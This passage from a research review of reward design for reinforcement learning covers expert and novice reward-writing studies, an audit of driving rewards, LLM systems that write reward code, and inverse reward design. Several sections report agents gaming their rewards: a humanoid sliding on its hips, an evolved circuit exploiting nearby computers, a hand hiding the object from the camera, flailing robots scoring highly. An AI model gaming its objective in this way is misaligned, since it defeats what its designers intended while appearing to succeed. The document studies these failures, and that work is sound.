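They first tested this without people. They generated 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty, excluding obviously wrong ones, and trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. They then repeated the training with a different discount factor or *learning rate*, which sets how far each new experience shifts the estimates. For each setting, they ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent fed during training.

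The rankings of rewards barely agreed across settings. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. For example, one reward gave 0.1 when the agent was fed and not thirsty, and −1 in every other state. Agents trained on it were fed for about 12,600 of 400,000 training steps with a discount factor of 0.99, and for about 94,000 with a discount factor of 0.8.

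The researchers then used 107 rewards that the participants had written to compare Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks. The agreement was again low, with τ from −0.08 to 0.25. In the most extreme case, one reward led to about 232,000 fed steps out of a million with one algorithm and 107 with another. Over 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick the largest gap and measure it again, but the remaining gap is still large. Randomness between training runs also pushes τ towards 0, so the rankings probably agree somewhat better than these figures suggest.

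The evidence that the participants themselves overfitted is weaker. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, Booth and colleagues counted 15 (68%) as having overfitted. They counted a participant if one of that person's earlier rewards beat the final one by 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 runs, with at least one of three standard algorithms. That averages only four steps per 200-step run. Some gaps were far larger. One participant abandoned a reward that gave about 28 fed steps per run with one of the algorithms and submitted another that gave 0.2. But the test didn't use the algorithm and settings each participant had chosen, so it can't distinguish people who tuned a reward to their own algorithm from people who picked a worse reward.

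A robotics team may need to retune the reward whenever its learning software changes. If researchers tune a reward with algorithm A and then use it to compare A with B, the comparison is unfair to B. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the task and stays fixed, and another that helps a particular algorithm learn and can change with that algorithm.

### An audit of driving rewards

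The Hungry Thirsty participants had an hour. The researchers whose driving rewards Knox and colleagues audited had as long as they liked, and their work had passed peer review. The audit covered 19 papers on RL for driving, ten of them in detail, usually with help from the people who had written them. It applied eight checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include shaping that could change the best policy? | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping |
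| Does it rank two drives in the order nearly everyone would? | 7 of 9 rewards failed |
| Does it accept more risk than people do? | 9 of 9 failed |
| Does it have a loophole that a policy can learn? | No blatant cases, one mild one |
| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | Not counted |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | Not counted |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | 8 of the 8 teams that described their process |
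| Does the paper leave out part of the problem's definition? | 9 of 10 |

Failing one of the first four checks means there is a problem with the reward. Failing one of the others is only a warning.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. In a simple version from Knox's lecture slides, a car that earns 1 for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 for crashing ends up with 3, while the parked car has 0.

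The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, an open driving simulator, works in much the same way:

reward = metres of progress + 0.05 × gain in speed in km/h − 0.00002 × damage − 2 × share of the car on the pavement − 2 × share of the car in the other lane

Knox and colleagues applied it to a 1 km route with a car that reaches 60 km/h and swerves fully into the other lane as it crashes. They measured damage on a scale from 0 to 1.

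| | Progress | Speed | Damage | Other lane | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crash halfway | 500 | 3 | −0.00002 | −2 | 501 |
| Arrive safely | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,003 |

On this scale, wrecking the car lowers the return by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. The sums are undiscounted, but discounting wouldn't reverse the order. With a discount factor of 0.99 for each tenth of a second, the crash at 60 km/h would still return roughly 160. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher return than staying parked, although one of these was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less.

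Ranking a crash above parking is harmless as long as the car can arrive safely, because arriving ranks higher still. The order matters when a policy is unreliable and the alternative is not to drive. The third check therefore asks how unreliable a policy can be before the reward favours staying put. One of the two rewards that passed the second check was for crossing a junction. It gave −0.01 for every fifth of a second, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. A four-second crossing returns 0.8, a crash halfway returns −10.1, and waiting until time runs out after 20 seconds returns −1. If p is the chance of getting across safely, driving and waiting are equally good when

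0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p ≈ 0.835. So this reward favours driving over waiting even if the car crashes on nearly one crossing in six.

The strictest of the nine rewards allowed about one crash per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. The CARLA reward would need a crash penalty of about 2 million to require even those drivers' level of safety.

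Designers don't write such penalties because a policy that has barely begun to learn crashes constantly. With a penalty of 2 million, its best option is to stand still, so it never learns to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, or starting from a policy that can already drive. The published rewards used one number both to describe the task and to make training work, which Booth and colleagues also advise against.

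Shaping caused a similar confusion. The papers' reward functions rewarded cars for staying near the middle of the lane, steering straight or overtaking, and penalised them for changing lanes. These are rules of thumb for good driving, and they have obvious exceptions. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

Terms that describe outcomes are hard to write too. Measuring progress by the share of the route completed, a natural choice, gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most passengers would strongly prefer one to the other. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money, so that the weights come from what people will pay. Some prices already exist, such as the $11.6 million at which the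 US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life in 2020. Others, such as the price of frightening a passenger, would take more work to estimate. Nobody in the audit had tried this approach for driving.

This audit shows that the rewards contain errors, but it involved no driving, in simulation or otherwise, so it doesn't show how much worse the trained cars were as a result. A policy trained on a reward that barely penalises crashes might still avoid them, because a crash ends the run and the car earns no further reward for progress.

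### People who have never trained a robot

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) compared writing rewards with stating goals. They recruited 15 people online, ten of whom had never taken a course in AI, and showed them videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. After each video, the participants had to write an objective that would produce the behaviour they had just seen, once as a goal, by ticking the facts that should be true at the end, and once as a reward, by scoring combinations of a fact and an action.

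The researchers expected participants to do better with goals than with rewards, but in the main study participants got 18% of the goals right and 47% of the rewards. The usual mistake was to describe the steps of the task instead of its result, by including something that was true for only part of the video. For example, people ticked "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot puts the suitcase down before the end, and this made the goal impossible to achieve.

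In two smaller follow-ups, people did no worse with goals than with rewards. When the videos highlighted which facts had stopped being true, five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. Another 15 participants did a simplified version of the suitcase task, scoring facts without actions, and got 67% right with both methods. The low score for goals therefore came largely from the way the videos presented the task.

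| | Goals correct | Rewards correct | Answers per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 18% | 47% | 45 |
| Videos that highlight changing facts | 73% | 67% | 15 |
| Scores for facts only | 67% | 67% | 15 |

Even so, people much preferred goals. In the main study, rewards took about 80% longer to write than goals and were more mentally demanding (12.7 against 9.4 on a scale from 0 to 20), and 87% of participants found goals easier. A separate group of 15 did the reverse task, choosing which of three videos matched a given objective. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards, so reading a simple reward seems to be much easier than writing one.

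The 47% figure is a little high. Rani and colleagues counted a reward as correct if the behaviour in the video was among the best possible, even if other behaviours were equally good. A reward of zero for everything would pass that test. Without the answers that allowed several behaviours, the share drops to 38%. The comparison also uses 45 answers from only 15 people, and someone who misunderstands the scoring in one task will probably misunderstand it in the next.

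The novices had an easier task than the experts in the Hungry Thirsty study, so their results don't show that novices write rewards about as well as experts. The novices had to reproduce one behaviour in one fixed setting, whereas the experts' rewards had to work in every layout, with the agent becoming thirsty at random. Both groups tended to reward the stages of a task, but the robots in the novices' videos couldn't get stuck in a loop. A novice's score for holding the suitcase does little harm if the robot can't go on collecting it, but an expert's score for having drunk some water keeps the agent at the water for the rest of the run.

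### Reports of exploited rewards

Much of the reputation of hand-written rewards comes from stories of robots or programs finding ways around them. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, 16 of them first-hand from the researchers involved. Several of the accounts concern robots or other physical devices.

In a standard task where a simulated humanoid is supposed to walk, designers usually end a run when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, mainly to save time. Batra and colleagues removed this rule while searching for unusual gaits, which they classified by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that a value near zero was impossible, since the robot would have to walk without using its feet. But the humanoid fell over at once and slid along on its hips, with its torso, hands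 and feet in the air. Until the rule was removed, nobody had noticed that the reward depended on it to keep the robot upright.

Another exploit took place in real hardware. In 2002, Bird and Layzell tried to build an electronic circuit that would produce a steady wave, using an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a design and keeps the best. They withheld the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. Their scoring formula gave some credit for any output and more for a signal that was stable over a two-millisecond sample. One circuit scored almost perfectly without generating a wave of its own. It had become a radio receiver and was amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. This exploit could only have appeared in the real world, because no simulator would have included those computers.

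In a third case, from 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which came closer to grasping an object. The people saw the scene from only one angle, and the robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The case shows that a reward that depends on what a camera can see can fail even when people do the scoring instead of a written formula.

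Most exploits are probably less dramatic. The mild loophole in the driving audit was in a racing game, where Jaritz and colleagues rewarded a car for its speed along the track and penalised it for straying from the centre. Because of the penalty, the trained car stayed near the middle instead of cutting corners as racing drivers do. It was slower than it could have been, but would have looked competent to someone watching.

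These accounts are good evidence that such failures happen and of how they happen, but they can't show how often, because nobody counts the successes. Twenty-six surprises would be alarming in 50 projects but rather reassuring in 50,000. Dharna and colleagues chose their accounts for being surprising, so they left out robots that learned what their designers asked them to learn. They may well be right that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI, but a collection of this kind can't establish it.

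Selection can also hide flaws. Knox and colleagues suspect that they found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers because trial and error had removed them. An engineer who sees a car going in circles changes the reward and has no reason to mention it in the published paper. The flaws that remain are more likely to have subtle effects, such as a car keeping to the middle of the track. An experiment with a fixed list of tasks, such as the one by Pan and colleagues, avoids both selection problems. But Pan and colleagues chose flawed rewards on purpose, so the share that led to reward hacking isn't an estimate for ordinary rewards.

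### People who demonstrate

Someone who gives a demonstration doesn't have to choose any numbers, but does have to get the robot to perform the task, which can be hard. Researchers at Stanford AI Lab reported in 2019 that they had asked people to use a joystick to move a robot arm smoothly to a black pad while avoiding an obstacle. When a person with long experience of controlling robots tried it, the arm moved jerkily and stopped before it reached the pad. Other people said they found the arm hard to control.

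The researchers attribute this to the arm having many joints while the joystick moves in only a few directions. With seven joints and two directions, for example, a person can control only part of the movement at a time, so they have to make a series of separate adjustments where a human arm would make one smooth sweep. The researchers add that people also struggle with more elaborate controllers, because these are less intuitive.

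A learning algorithm can't tell which parts of such a recording the person intended. The Stanford team used a form of IRL in which a reward function is more probable the more reward it gives to the demonstrations:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ exp(total reward that R gives to the demonstrations)

Suppose the reward has two features, closeness to the pad and distance from the obstacle, each averaged over the movement and measured from 0 to 1. If the squares of the two weights must add up to 1, the most probable weights are proportional to the demonstrated feature values.

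| Demonstration | Closeness to pad | Distance from obstacle | Most probable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the pad | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.6 |
| Stops short | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.8 |

Both people kept equally far from the obstacle. The second only failed to finish, yet the algorithm infers that avoiding the obstacle matters more than reaching the pad. If the obstacle is then moved nearer to the pad, going to the pad scores 1 for reaching the pad and 0.3 for avoiding the obstacle, while staying back scores 0.3 and 1. The robot goes to the pad under the first set of weights (0.98 against 0.84) and stays back under the second, by the same margin.

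The Stanford team saw much the same thing on a real robot arm. They had 15 people train the robot, then tested it in a slightly different layout. In one recorded example, the robot that had learned from demonstrations alone avoided the obstacle so strongly that it never tried to reach the pad, and many participants had similar trouble. People can often recognise a good movement they cannot produce, and participants overwhelmingly gave better ratings to a robot that had also learned from their choices between pairs of movements.

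That result comes from one task, one joystick and one research group, which had developed the method that performed best. A different interface might have produced much better recordings. Crusher's drivers gave demonstrations good enough to compete with hand tuning, probably in part because they had to control little more than steering and speed. The quality of a demonstration seems to depend at least as much on the machine and its controls as on the person's skill.

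A fluent demonstration can also show the wrong behavior. Knox and colleagues mention the fear that many passengers have felt when a driver brakes later than they would like, even though the stop is safe. A recording of that drive shows when the driver chose to brake, but not how the passenger felt about it. Even the driver may dislike the late braking when riding as a passenger in a car that learned from the recording.

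None of these studies asked the same people to both write a reward and give demonstrations for the same task, with equal time for each. Rani and colleagues came closest because each of their participants used two methods, but neither method was demonstration. The Stanford participants demonstrated a task but did not write a reward for it. Without such a study, we can't tell whether the 53% of experts who wrote an invalid reward for Hungry Thirsty would have done better by giving demonstrations.

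## Experiments with language models that write reward code

The trial and error by which most experts design rewards repeats the same few steps, so it is an obvious job to automate. Since 2023, many research groups have given it to language models, using some version of this loop:

1. The model reads a description of the task, usually along with the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions as short programs.
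2. Ordinary RL software trains a policy on each one in simulation.
3. The system scores the policies and picks the best reward.
4. The model reads how training went under that reward and writes a new batch based on it.

For the mug robot, the training record might show that the penalty for spilling hardly changed while the penalty for time shrank, and the model might respond by raising the weight on spilling. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a run in which a model wrote eight reward programs for a simulated arm that has to press a button. All eight passed the automatic checks, but the best one produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never did. These systems try so many rewards because nobody can detect such differences without training the policies.

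### Eureka and its human baseline

The best-known early system is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4, then a leading model, wrote 16 rewards in each of five rounds, and the team ran the search five times per task, for up to 400 rewards. After each round, GPT-4 received the policy's score on the task metric and the value of each term in the best reward at intervals during training. Leaving out the values of the separate terms lowered the average score on nine of the tasks by 28.6%.

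Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The human experts' rewards were the reward functions that came with two public benchmarks. Active RL researchers wrote them, so they are a reasonable standard, but each task had only one human reward, which was compared with the best of several hundred generated by Eureka. Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other. The total is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the reported figure seems to count ties as wins. However, the training settings suited the human rewards, which put Eureka at some disadvantage.

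A bigger limitation is that Eureka chose its rewards using the same task metric that was later used for the comparison. Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each final reward, so one lucky run can't explain the result. But the result shows only that the search is good at raising a metric that somebody has supplied. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka cannot define good performance for itself.

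Ma and colleagues recognised that the metric might not match what people want. In a further test, a person described how a simulated humanoid's running should change, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. A large majority of 20 outside viewers preferred the new running style to the one selected using the metric, even though the new style was a bit slower.

A reward that works in simulation may also fail on a real machine. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that a reward Eureka found using only simulation produced a forward speed of 0.0 m/s on a real four-legged robot. *DrEureka* (2024), a follow-up to Eureka, asks the model to write rewards that encourage stable, smooth motion and to choose how much to vary the simulator's physics during training. On real terrain, its policies ran 34% faster and went 20% farther than policies trained with human-designed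 rewards and settings.

### Six methods on equal terms

Later systems changed almost every part of Eureka's loop. But each team used its own language model, simulator and training software, so it was hard to tell which changes had helped. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that expresses 14 published methods as different settings of one program, and compares six of them on 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and all but one of the methods trained 40 policies per search.

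The tasks come from four collections. In Meta-World, a robot arm does tasks such as opening drawers, and in Gym MuJoCo, simple bodies run, hop or swim. In Assistax, an arm helps a patient with feeding or scratching, and in HumanoidBench, a humanoid walks or crawls. REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards instead of only the current best, did best overall and fell behind only on HumanoidBench. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest. CARD trained only four policies per search, a tenth as many as the other methods. It did worse, but by less than that difference might suggest.

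BIRD's developers then tested 30 design choices by adding each to existing methods on nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the last version
- summarising the feedback before the model reads it
- ranking rewards by task success
- letting the model see its previous four turns

Most of the other 26 had small or uncertain effects, including several that the developers had proposed themselves. Some may still help on particular tasks, because the effects varied a lot and nine tasks is a small sample. If none of the 30 had any effect, roughly one would still look helpful by chance at the usual 95% level, so the four are unlikely to all be flukes, though one might be.

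Repeated revision also mattered less than Eureka's results had suggested. Ma and colleagues had called it indispensable, because two rounds of 16 rewards beat a single round of 32. With a fixed budget of 16 rewards, BIRD's developers found that the number of rounds made little difference on seven of ten Meta-World tasks. On the other three, a single round did worst. Revision may have mattered less because Claude Opus 5 writes a good reward on the first attempt more often than GPT-4 did.

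Revision also did not bring the generated rewards closer to the human-written rewards for the same tasks. The developers measured distance in a way that ignores potential-based shaping. On Meta-World, the average distance rose slightly over five rounds of revision for every method they measured, and a reward's closeness to the human one did not predict how well its policy performed. An engineer who checks a generated reward against a familiar one may therefore learn little about how the robot will behave.

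The developers also built two methods of their own. They started from RDA, in which a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) judges frames from videos of the trained policies. They tried 24 variations on four Meta-World tasks and arrived at ERA-U, which adds five simple changes to RDA:

- The model describes its design idea before it writes the code.
- Training keeps the policy version with the highest return under its own reward.
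- The judge gives a continuous score.
- The judge sees numbers from the simulator as well as images.
- The search keeps its current reward unless a new one beats it.

ERA-U ranks rewards by the model's judgement, without access to the benchmark's score during its search. ERA-S is the same except that it ranks them by that score. ERA-S came first over the 21 tasks and ERA-U second, and they kept those places when the developers left out every task they had used during development. No method did best on every task. ERA-S had the highest average on nine of 20 tasks, excluding one on which every method got full marks.

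On three of the four collections, ERA-S and most of the other methods rank their generated rewards using the hand-written reward that came with the benchmark, so any mistake in the hand-written reward carries over into the selection.

### High scores for strange behaviour

To check whether the scores matched human judgement, two of BIRD's developers rated how fully the robot completed its task in 257 video clips. For most clips, they also rated how natural the behaviour looked. They did not know which method had produced each clip. Scores and completion ratings in the table run from 0 to 1. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the scores and completion ratings put the clips in the same order.

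| Collection | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

A video clearly shows whether a drawer is open. But in Assistax, the raters gave higher marks than the benchmark did, often because the camera was too far away to show whether the tool was touching the patient. In HumanoidBench, the benchmark gave higher marks than the raters did, crediting movement that they did not regard as walking or crawling.

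Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% on the benchmark's reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed. The developers then scripted one controller that hops while facing backwards and another that rocks in place. Both earned comparable rewards, so the fault lies in the reward rather than the training.

The formula for crawling, from *HumanoidBench* (2024), helps to explain this. At each step inside the tunnel, the robot earns

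0.1 × low effort + 0.25 × height + 0.25 × orientation + 0.4 × speed

where each quantity runs from 0 to 1. A robot that holds a crawling pose without moving earns at least 0.6 per step, or 600 over a run of 1,000 steps. A return of 700 counts as success, so the robot needs only a quarter of the speed term to make up the difference. No term describes how the arms and legs should move, and flailing costs at most a tenth of the reward. Many participants in the Hungry Thirsty study made a similar mistake when they rewarded a fairly good state that the agent could stay in for the whole run.

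In the Assistax benchmark, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reward but at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

Two raters are enough to show that a high score can go with bizarre behaviour, since one clear example is sufficient and few people would call rocking in place walking. The 3 kN force was measured in the simulator, so it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. But the raters had helped to write the study and knew its purpose. On the clips both saw, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 for completion (24 clips) but only 0.54 for naturalness (17 clips). Their ratings can't show how other people would judge a borderline gait, or how often automated methods produce bad ones.

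The low average ratings are better evidence of a problem than the correlation of 0.26, which is particularly uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.47, and it comes from just two tasks. Nearly all the clips also got very low ratings, which leaves little variation for estimating a correlation.

### Feedback from video

Eureka's feedback is numerical, and the numbers can be nearly the same whether a humanoid pushes a package to its destination or throws it there. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) introduces RDA, which is designed to distinguish such behaviors. In RDA, GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks, looks at frames from the trained policy's runs, and gives each subtask a score with a written reason. It then revises the subtasks and the reward.

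In one run, the humanoid moved the package by leaning on it with its torso. GPT-5 had listed placing both hands on the package as a subtask, and it gave the humanoid half credit for this. It then multiplied the reward for forward motion by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so that pushing without both hands earned almost no reward. The policy had reached full success on this task early in the search, but its rating for following the instruction kept rising, from 0.30 to 0.68.

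Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka and with the benchmarks' own dense rewards. RDA and Eureka both used GPT-5. "Alignment" in the table is a rating of how well the behaviour followed the instruction.

| | Tabletop tasks: alignment | Tabletop tasks: success | Humanoid tasks: alignment | Humanoid tasks: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
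| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The video analysis had little effect on whether the humanoid succeeded, but a large effect on how it did so. In a separate test on two tasks, adding both the video analysis and the reuse of earlier policies to Eureka raised alignment from 0.31 to 0.82.

However, the alignment ratings come from GPT-4.1, not from people. To reduce bias, Lee and colleagues chose a different model from the one that guided the search, but two models from the same company may well overlook the same things. BIRD's developers found that on poor policies, their own model judge was about as close to the benchmark score as human raters were. On the best policies, its average error was about 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for people. These figures are very uncertain, but if the pattern is real, a video judge gets worse at ranking policies just as the search starts to produce good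 ones.

In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) combined video feedback with a memory of earlier attempts. Their system stores each reward in a tree with its policy, a critique of the video and the lessons from the attempt. If a change makes the behaviour worse, the model can go back to an earlier reward and try something else. They tested it on seven simulated tasks, most of which specify a style of movement, such as a trot or canter for a four-legged robot.

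Three vision-language models that had played no part in the search rated ROOT's policies 4.14 out of 5 on average, against 3.56 for the best of five other methods. On three of the tasks, removing the memory cut the average rating from 3.98 to 2.80, and removing the video critique as well cut it to 1.84. People who compared pairs of videos preferred ROOT's policy in 51% to 63% of cases, depending on the task and excluding ties, and 51% is barely above chance. The reported margins of error come from repeated runs of one chosen policy, not from repeated searches, so a lucky search could account for some of ROOT's lead.

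The same experiment gives a good reason to distrust ratings from video. Language to Rewards, the older method that averaged 3.56, got 4.61 out of 5 from the models for its trot, but only 9.8% on a measure calculated from survival, speed, foot contacts and smoothness. Another method's trot got 3.94 from the models and 0% on that measure. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that such ratings alone cannot establish correct coordination.

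In tests on a real robot, with seven or eight trials per controller, ROOT's trot had more regular steps than the manufacturer's controller or a policy trained on a hand-written reward. However, the manufacturer's controller kept the diagonal pairs of legs more closely synchronized.

### The work that automation leaves

These systems take over most of the work of writing reward terms, choosing weights and retraining. But they use a lot of computing because, as *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) notes, methods like Eureka and RDA judge each reward by training a full policy on it. Lee and colleagues needed 20 to 40 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid one. The experiments measure computing time much better than they measure the engineering hours saved. Still, a team that would otherwise spend weeks adjusting weights would probably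 accept the extra computing.

People still have to decide what counts as success. Eureka needs a task metric, and ERA-S needs the benchmark's own measure. RDA can rank rewards without either, but its prompts include the code that defines success. ROOT starts from a sentence, which leaves the model to interpret words like "canter". People often get the definition wrong too. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed robot runs, about a quarter of which involved a success test that contradicted the instruction or checked for something the instruction never mentioned. BIRD's developers found inaccurate task descriptions in their own study, and camera angles that hid the result. The model judge had scored those clips anyway, and people noticed the problem only when they looked at the clips.

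Automation also creates a second opportunity for reward hacking. In addition to a policy exploiting the reward it trains on, a search through 40 or 400 rewards can exploit the measure that ranks them. An engineer who saw a robot crush a patient's arm would discard the reward it was trained on, even if that reward scored well, but an automatic search would keep it unless the measure included force.

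Newer systems automate more than the reward. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), which uses GPT-6 Astra, the agent also builds the simulated task and the test of success. A household could ask such a system for a robot that brings coffee without deciding how heavily to penalize each spilled millilitre. Someone would still have to check that the test counts spills and bumped elbows, and that the simulator can detect them.

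## Experiments that combine written rewards, demonstrations and preferences

An automatic search optimizes its measure of success exactly as written, even in environments that nobody considered when writing it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating a written reward as evidence of what the engineer wants. An engineer writes a reward with certain environments in mind and checks that the robot behaves well in them, so the reward is good evidence for those environments but weak evidence for others. This fits the Hungry Thirsty experts whose rewards worked in some layouts and failed in others.

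### Inverse reward design

The method resembles IRL, except that the robot starts from a written reward instead of a demonstration:

1. Compute how the robot would behave in the design environment if it maximised the written reward w̃. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals of that behaviour.
2. For each candidate true reward w, compute how good that behaviour would be. The method assumes that designers are more likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour:

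   P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

   where a larger β means a more reliable designer.
3. Apply Bayes' rule to get a probability for each candidate:

   P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the probability of w before anyone wrote a reward, and Z(w) sums the exponential term over all the rewards the designer could have written. Without Z(w), a candidate that gave every behaviour a high reward would look likely whichever reward the designer wrote.

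Suppose a robot has to cross a garden, either over 4 cells of grass or around them on 6 cells of dirt. Dirt costs 1 per cell, and the true cost of grass is either 1 or 3 per cell, with equal probability. The engineer writes a cost of 2 for grass, so the robot takes the dirt route. That route is worse if grass really costs 1 (6 against 4), but much better if grass costs 3 (6 against 12). With β = 1, and with half of all possible written rewards leading to each route, the probability that grass costs 3 rises from 50% to about 89%.

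The engineer's reward has no term for lava, which amounts to a reward of 0 per cell. Because the garden has no lava, a reward of −10 or +10 per cell would have led to the same behaviour there. The written reward therefore doesn't change the probabilities of the three values.

The robot now moves to a place with lava. The direct route crosses 2 cells of dirt and 3 of lava, and a detour crosses 9 cells of dirt.

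| Reward per cell of lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −32 | −9 |
| 0, as written | −2 | −9 |
| +10 | 28 | −9 |
| Average | −2 | −9 |
| Worst case | −32 | −9 |

A robot that maximises the written reward drives through the lava. A robot that maximises the average of the three candidate rewards does the same, because averaging discards the uncertainty about which one is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot choose the path whose lowest reward across the candidates is highest, which here is the detour.

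However, the route that worst-case planning picks can depend on the reference point from which scores are measured. If the software measures every route relative to the direct one, the direct route scores 0 under all three candidates, and the detour scores 23, −7 and −37. The detour now has the lower worst-case score, so the robot drives through the lava, even though the candidates haven't changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points, and the average feature totals from the design environment worked best. They suspect this was because their test maps looked much like their design maps, so it may not hold elsewhere.

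"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated grids. The maps used to design the reward were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also contained 5% lava. In the easier version, the robot had a detector for each terrain. In the harder one, it received 50 noisy numbers per cell and had no lava detector. In both, a robot using the method entered lava less often than one that simply maximized the written reward. Every method performed worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

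The same inference helped against a simple form of reward hacking. The robot had two sensors whose readings always matched in the design environment, and the written reward relied on one of them. In the test, some cells registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A reward based on either sensor fitted the evidence equally well, so the cautious robot went to a cell that registered as the target on both.

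No people took part in these experiments, and the software either drew the written rewards at random or used fixed ones. A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would turn out to be good. If lava were worth +10 in the example, the robot would give up 37 points by taking the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) measured this loss with a robot that keeps learning about the reward. While the robot was still unsure, the cautious planner chose very safe routes with much lower reward. The gap closed at about the time the robot became nearly certain of the reward, and by then an ordinary planner did just as well.

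### A separate reward for each environment

If a written reward is evidence about one set of environments, a designer could write several rewards and let software combine them. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) tried this in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* because tuning one reward for many environments is frustrating. A change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. Their method multiplies the likelihoods from step 2, one for each environment, and plans with the average of the resulting distribution.

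The mug robot shows why this can work. In the original house, the household wants the long route, which any spill weight above 1 produces. Suppose that with a pram in the hall, the household prefers the short route, which requires a weight below about 2.7. An engineer might write 5 for the original house and 0.5 for the one with the pram. Each weight produces the wrong route in the other house, but together they imply that the true weight is between 1 and about 2.7.

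Ratner and colleagues ran two main studies with people recruited online. In the first, 30 people set the weights for different terrains on five grid maps by moving sliders. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a simulated seven-jointed arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Everyone used both methods, writing a separate reward for each environment and a single reward for all of them. To give the task a right answer, the researchers showed people the path that a hidden reward produced and asked them to reproduce it. They then tested the rewards in environments that people had not seen while designing, and measured quality by *regret*, the true reward the robot loses compared with the best possible path.

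On average, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time than writing a single reward and led to 69.8% less regret, and people rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. In the grid study, everyone used the separate method first, so any benefit from practice went to the single-reward method. The inference explained only part of the difference in regret. Treating the single reward as evidence too reduced its regret, but the regret was still significantly higher than with separate rewards.

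The advantage was smaller over a wider range of problems. In follow-up studies that varied the difficulty and number of maps, separate design reduced time by 25.7% and regret by 43.6% on average. The reduction in time was clear with five maps but not statistically significant with three, seven or nine. Separate design helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. When every map contains all five, designing for one map is as hard as designing for all of them together, and when each contains only two, the trade-off is easy with either method.

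These studies differ most from real engineering in that participants could see the behaviour they were aiming for. An engineer has to imagine it, and what they want in one house may conflict with what they want in another, so that no single reward fits both.

### Letting software choose the test cases

Somebody still has to think of the pram. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, gave part of that job to the software. After each reward the designer writes, their system searches a large set of simulated environments for the one where a further reward would be most informative. For a possible new environment M, it estimates

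information gain = H(w | rewards so far) − expected H(w | rewards so far and a reward for M)

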